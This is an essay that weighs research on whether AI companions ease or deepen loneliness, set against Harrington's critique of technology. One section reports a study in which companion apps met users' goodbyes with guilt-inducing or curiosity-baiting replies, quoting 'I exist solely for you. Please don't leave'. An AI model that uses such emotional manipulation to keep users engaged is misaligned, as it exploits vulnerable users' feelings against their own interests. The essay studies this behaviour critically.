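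People wearing headphones at a silent disco can still bond if they move together. In *Silent disco*, Tarr, Launay and Dunbar (2016) had strangers dance either in time with one another or partly or wholly out of time. Those who danced in synchrony felt closer to one another afterwards and could bear more pain, which the researchers took as a sign that their bodies had released endorphins, but they were no more cooperative in an economic game. Improbable Research's *The analgesic effects of dancing in synch (study)* (2018) gives the number of participants as 94 and quotes the finding that just moving in time with the music was not enough. Harrington's description of isolated dancers would be more accurate where each person dances to a different song.

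### Who will form families

Harrington ends with what she calls cold comfort. If technology makes people lonely, she argues, those who still manage to form relationships and have children will be the people who value human connection enough to resist the pull of digital life. They won't necessarily be the cleverest or richest. She concludes that the future therefore belongs "to Nature, and to God".

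The dating figures make this doubtful. Kowal and colleagues cite research in which 39% of new American couples in 2017 had met online, more than in any other way. Many future parents will therefore have met through the devices that she expects the survivors to resist. She could reply that they used the technology for a purpose and then stopped, which would fit her advice elsewhere to use digital tools deliberately. But in that case the useful skill is knowing when to stop, and a dating site can be part of a good life.

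### From phones to AI companions

Harrington does not apply the essay to AI companions, so this is an inference from her argument. Her first step carries over easily, because an AI companion offers its user a world that suits him, where even his conversation partner can be to his taste. The second step carries over too, since a wife whose husband is typing on the sofa is shut out whether he is writing to a friend or to a chatbot.

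Harrington's case is stronger for AI companions than for phones, because a phone gives access to what she calls "sentient others who talk back". When a man ignores his wife to text his brother, his brother gets the attention she loses, but when he texts an AI companion, no other person gets it.

The third step, that there are fewer chances to meet people, depends on what the chatbot replaces. If someone talks to an AI companion instead of going to the pub, there is one fewer person at the pub to meet. The chatbot doesn't have this effect if it replaces watching television, and it may not if the user can't leave the house.

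The evidence about online couples does not apply to AI companions, because it describes people who used a machine to find each other and then, for the most part, lived together. A dating site succeeds when two of its users meet and stop using it, whereas a lonely man could talk to an AI companion every evening for years without meeting anybody through it.

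## Do studies show that AI companions deepen isolation?

Researchers can test whether that man would grow lonelier. An AI companion might comfort him this evening but leave him no better off in a month and keep him away from other people, so each effect needs its own evidence.

### Relief in the moment

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) describes a 15-minute experiment with 601 people recruited online. Some chatted with an AI companion, some with a chatbot that posed as a person, and some with another participant. Others watched YouTube or sat alone without a device. Average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 points among people who knowingly used the chatbot, and from 38.4 to 31.3 among those who talked to a human. It rose among those who sat alone. YouTube viewers felt slightly less lonely, but that change could have been due to chance.

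About half the recruits failed a check on whether they had understood the questions, which left small groups of 54 people with the chatbot and 46 with a human partner. The results held when the researchers put most of the excluded people back in. The human partner was also a stranger doing a paid survey, which is a low standard for human company.

In a longer experiment, 314 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week. Their loneliness fell by about six points per session. A control group of 362 people only reported how lonely they felt each day. Both groups became less lonely over the week and the gap between them did not grow, so each session seems to have brought relief that didn't build up. The control group had no other assigned activity, so the experiment can't show whether talking to a chatbot works better than phoning a friend.

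*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a study in which texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned peer. The human pairs had first met briefly in person, though, which may have helped them.

De Freitas and colleagues used GPT-3 for the 15-minute test and GPT-4 for the week-long one, and both models are now several generations old. A current chatbot might comfort people more or keep them talking longer.

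These results weaken any claim that the comfort is imaginary. They barely weaken Harrington's wider account, since she already says that devices give people a world closer to their own tastes. De Freitas and colleagues think their chatbot worked mainly because it made people feel heard. The results don't affect her moral claim about what a relationship is, because by her standard a man could have a perfect score on every well-being scale and still have nobody who needs him.

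### Who turns to an AI companion

Surveys of existing users give much worse results for AI companions. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but about half described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Those who used it mainly for companionship had lower well-being than other users (coefficient −0.48). The gap was wider among people who used the chatbots intensively or confided in them a lot. In the chat histories that 237 participants donated, companionship use was also associated with lower well-being.

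After the researchers controlled for companionship use, more intensive chatbot use was associated with higher self-reported well-being.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) announced the paper's publication in Nature Human Behaviour. The headline claims more than the data support, because the team surveyed people only once, had no comparison group of non-users, and included loneliness as just one of six items in its well-being score. Zhang and colleagues say that people with low well-being may be more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot in the first place.

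This is the problem of self-selection, and an invented example shows how badly it can mislead. Suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely and score 8 out of 10 on a loneliness scale, while the other 800 score 3. Half of the lonely people but only 40 of the others start using an AI companion, which lowers each user's score by one point. The 140 users now average about 5.6 and the 860 non-users about 3.6. A survey would show that users are about two points lonelier, even though the companion made each of them less lonely.

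There is good reason to think that lonely or distressed people are more likely to turn to AI companions. In the Character.AI survey, people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes interviews with 18 users, who often said they had turned to an AI companion during loneliness, grief or a break-up. The same researchers found more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts in Replika users' Reddit posts than in those of comparison groups. The comparison groups help account for self-selection only if their members were going through similar troubles.

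Still, Zhang and colleagues looked for evidence that AI companions make up for a lack of friends and found none, and self-selection does not change that. If the companions did make up for it, isolated people who used them for companionship should have had a smaller well-being deficit than other isolated people.

### Weeks and months

Random assignment avoids self-selection because the groups differ at the start only by chance. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger trials, run by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. They had 981 people talk to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned whether participants typed or spoke and what they talked about. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Everyone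 used a chatbot, so these changes could have had another cause, such as the holidays.

Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. This is only limited support for Harrington, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Someone having a bad month may well talk for longer, so self-selection is again a possible explanation.

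Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to talk to Replika or to play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ in loneliness or social health. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

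A much larger British trial also found no change in loneliness, but it did find growing attachment. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, to make it warmer or colder towards its user. They had 2,028 adults each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones had no detectable effect on emotional health or on social health, a measure that combined loneliness and social connection.

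The warmer versions were 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale at first, but only 4 points more by the twentieth conversation. People who used them were also sadder when conversations ended and keener to seek AI companionship in future. About 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 11 who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot instead of political ones with a cold chatbot. The pattern resembles the "limbic capitalism" that Harrington describes.

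These trials are evidence against the claim that a few minutes a day with a chatbot makes an ordinary adult lonelier within a month. They are less informative about someone like Travis Butterworth, who thought of his chatbot as his wife, because most participants had not gone looking for an AI companion and were paid to use one briefly. The models were also less capable than today's.

The longer-term evidence is more worrying but less certain. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. They surveyed participants about their natural chatbot use four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. When people used chatbots more for social purposes, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional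 isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling more disconnected.

Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory. Their results fit the loop in Harrington's Valentine's Day essay, but only one of the two measures suggests that chatbot use makes people lonelier. Following people over time doesn't fully remove self-selection. For example, a divorce between two surveys could make someone lonelier and lead them to a chatbot.

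### Time with other people

Harrington's argument depends heavily on the idea that AI companions displace human contact. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, looked for this effect by resurveying Character.AI users about a year after a first survey. Of the 1,182 original participants, 439 answered again. Those who were using chatbots more intensively by then spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Both links were weak, with coefficients of −0.17 and about 0.15.

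The follow-up lacks evidence Harrington would want on whether time with other people had fallen, because the researchers asked about it only in the second survey. Chatbots may have taken the place of friends, or people who saw few friends may have had more time for chatbots. The loss of 63% of the sample also weakens the study, although the researchers adjusted for it as far as they could.

A better test comes from people who mostly used AI for work. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 ChatGPT users between May and July 2026 and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked more than thirty services. The two-week group saw more people in person and became less lonely than the one-day group, though the effect on loneliness was small (a tenth of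 a standard deviation). They were still less lonely two weeks after the break ended.

Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking a chatbot. Others had spent more time in conversation, though 42% of the written answers described little or no change in social life. Participants knew what they were giving up, so some may have made a special effort to see people. More of the one-day group also dropped out, 26% compared with 14%.

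This trial supports Harrington on displacement more directly than any of the studies of AI companions, and its result resembles that of the experiment in which people who blocked mobile internet spent more time socialising. It also fits her older essay about the duck and the loom, in which the dull machine does more damage than the lifelike one. About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. The trial therefore can't show whether a man who gave up an AI girlfriend would call a friend instead or lose his only conversation of the day.

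The collective part of Harrington's argument remains untested. *Living with AI Companions* also raises the possibility that users' family and friends lose out, but testing this would require studying those people, and these studies measured only the users.

### What happens when users say goodbye

The evidence for the commercial part of Harrington's case is stronger. De Freitas, whose experiments found that chatbots relieve loneliness, also studied how companion apps respond when users try to leave. In some of the chat records he and his colleagues examined, 11% to 23% of conversations included a goodbye, a clear signal to the app that it is about to lose the user's attention.

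De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps, including Replika and Character.AI. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange a few messages with a companion and then say goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companion's reply used one of six manipulative tactics. Some tried to make the user feel guilty, and others hinted at something the user would miss by leaving. One example was "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave".

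The researchers then tried these tactics in controlled chats with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative replies increased activity after people said goodbye, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The same replies made them more likely to say they would quit the app, so companies that use these tactics may eventually lose customers.

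This is good evidence for Harrington's view that businesses exploit intimate desires, and for the narrower complaint of "cruel companionship". It doesn't show that every company planned the tactics. Many of the apps earn more when people stay longer, but a chatbot that imitates a clingy lover could produce such lines without anyone asking for them. The researchers also didn't test whether the extra minutes make anyone more isolated.

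### Men and women

Both men and women use AI romantic partners. In 2025 the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University published a survey of romantic AI use among American adults. Content Engine's *Virtual Valentines?* reports that nearly one in five had chatted with an AI romantic partner. Young men stood out in the results, according to Dolan (2025) in *Romantic AI use is surprisingly common and linked to poorer mental health*. However, the survey covered AI-generated sexual images as well as chatbots, and the gap between men's and women's use may not be the same size for both.

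*Secret Soulmates* is a later Wheatley Institute survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30. Of those who were dating, engaged or married, 15% regularly talked to a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner, and men were only slightly more likely than women to use one. This supports Dee's objection that critics think too much about male customers. It also weakens the theory that AI girlfriends appeal mainly because they free men from women's power over them.

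Romance is only one kind of AI companionship. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had used general AI chatbots for some kind of companionship in the previous six months. Kirk and colleagues found a similar figure of 33% over a year among their British participants, but only 5% had used a product designed for companionship.

In the first round of the Character.AI follow-up study, 59% of participants were in a relationship. In the earlier survey, single people were slightly less likely than others to give companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot. These surveys suggest that Harrington should worry about people who already have a partner and talk to a chatbot in secret, as well as the kind of man her theory brings to mind, who has an AI girlfriend because he has given up on finding a wife.
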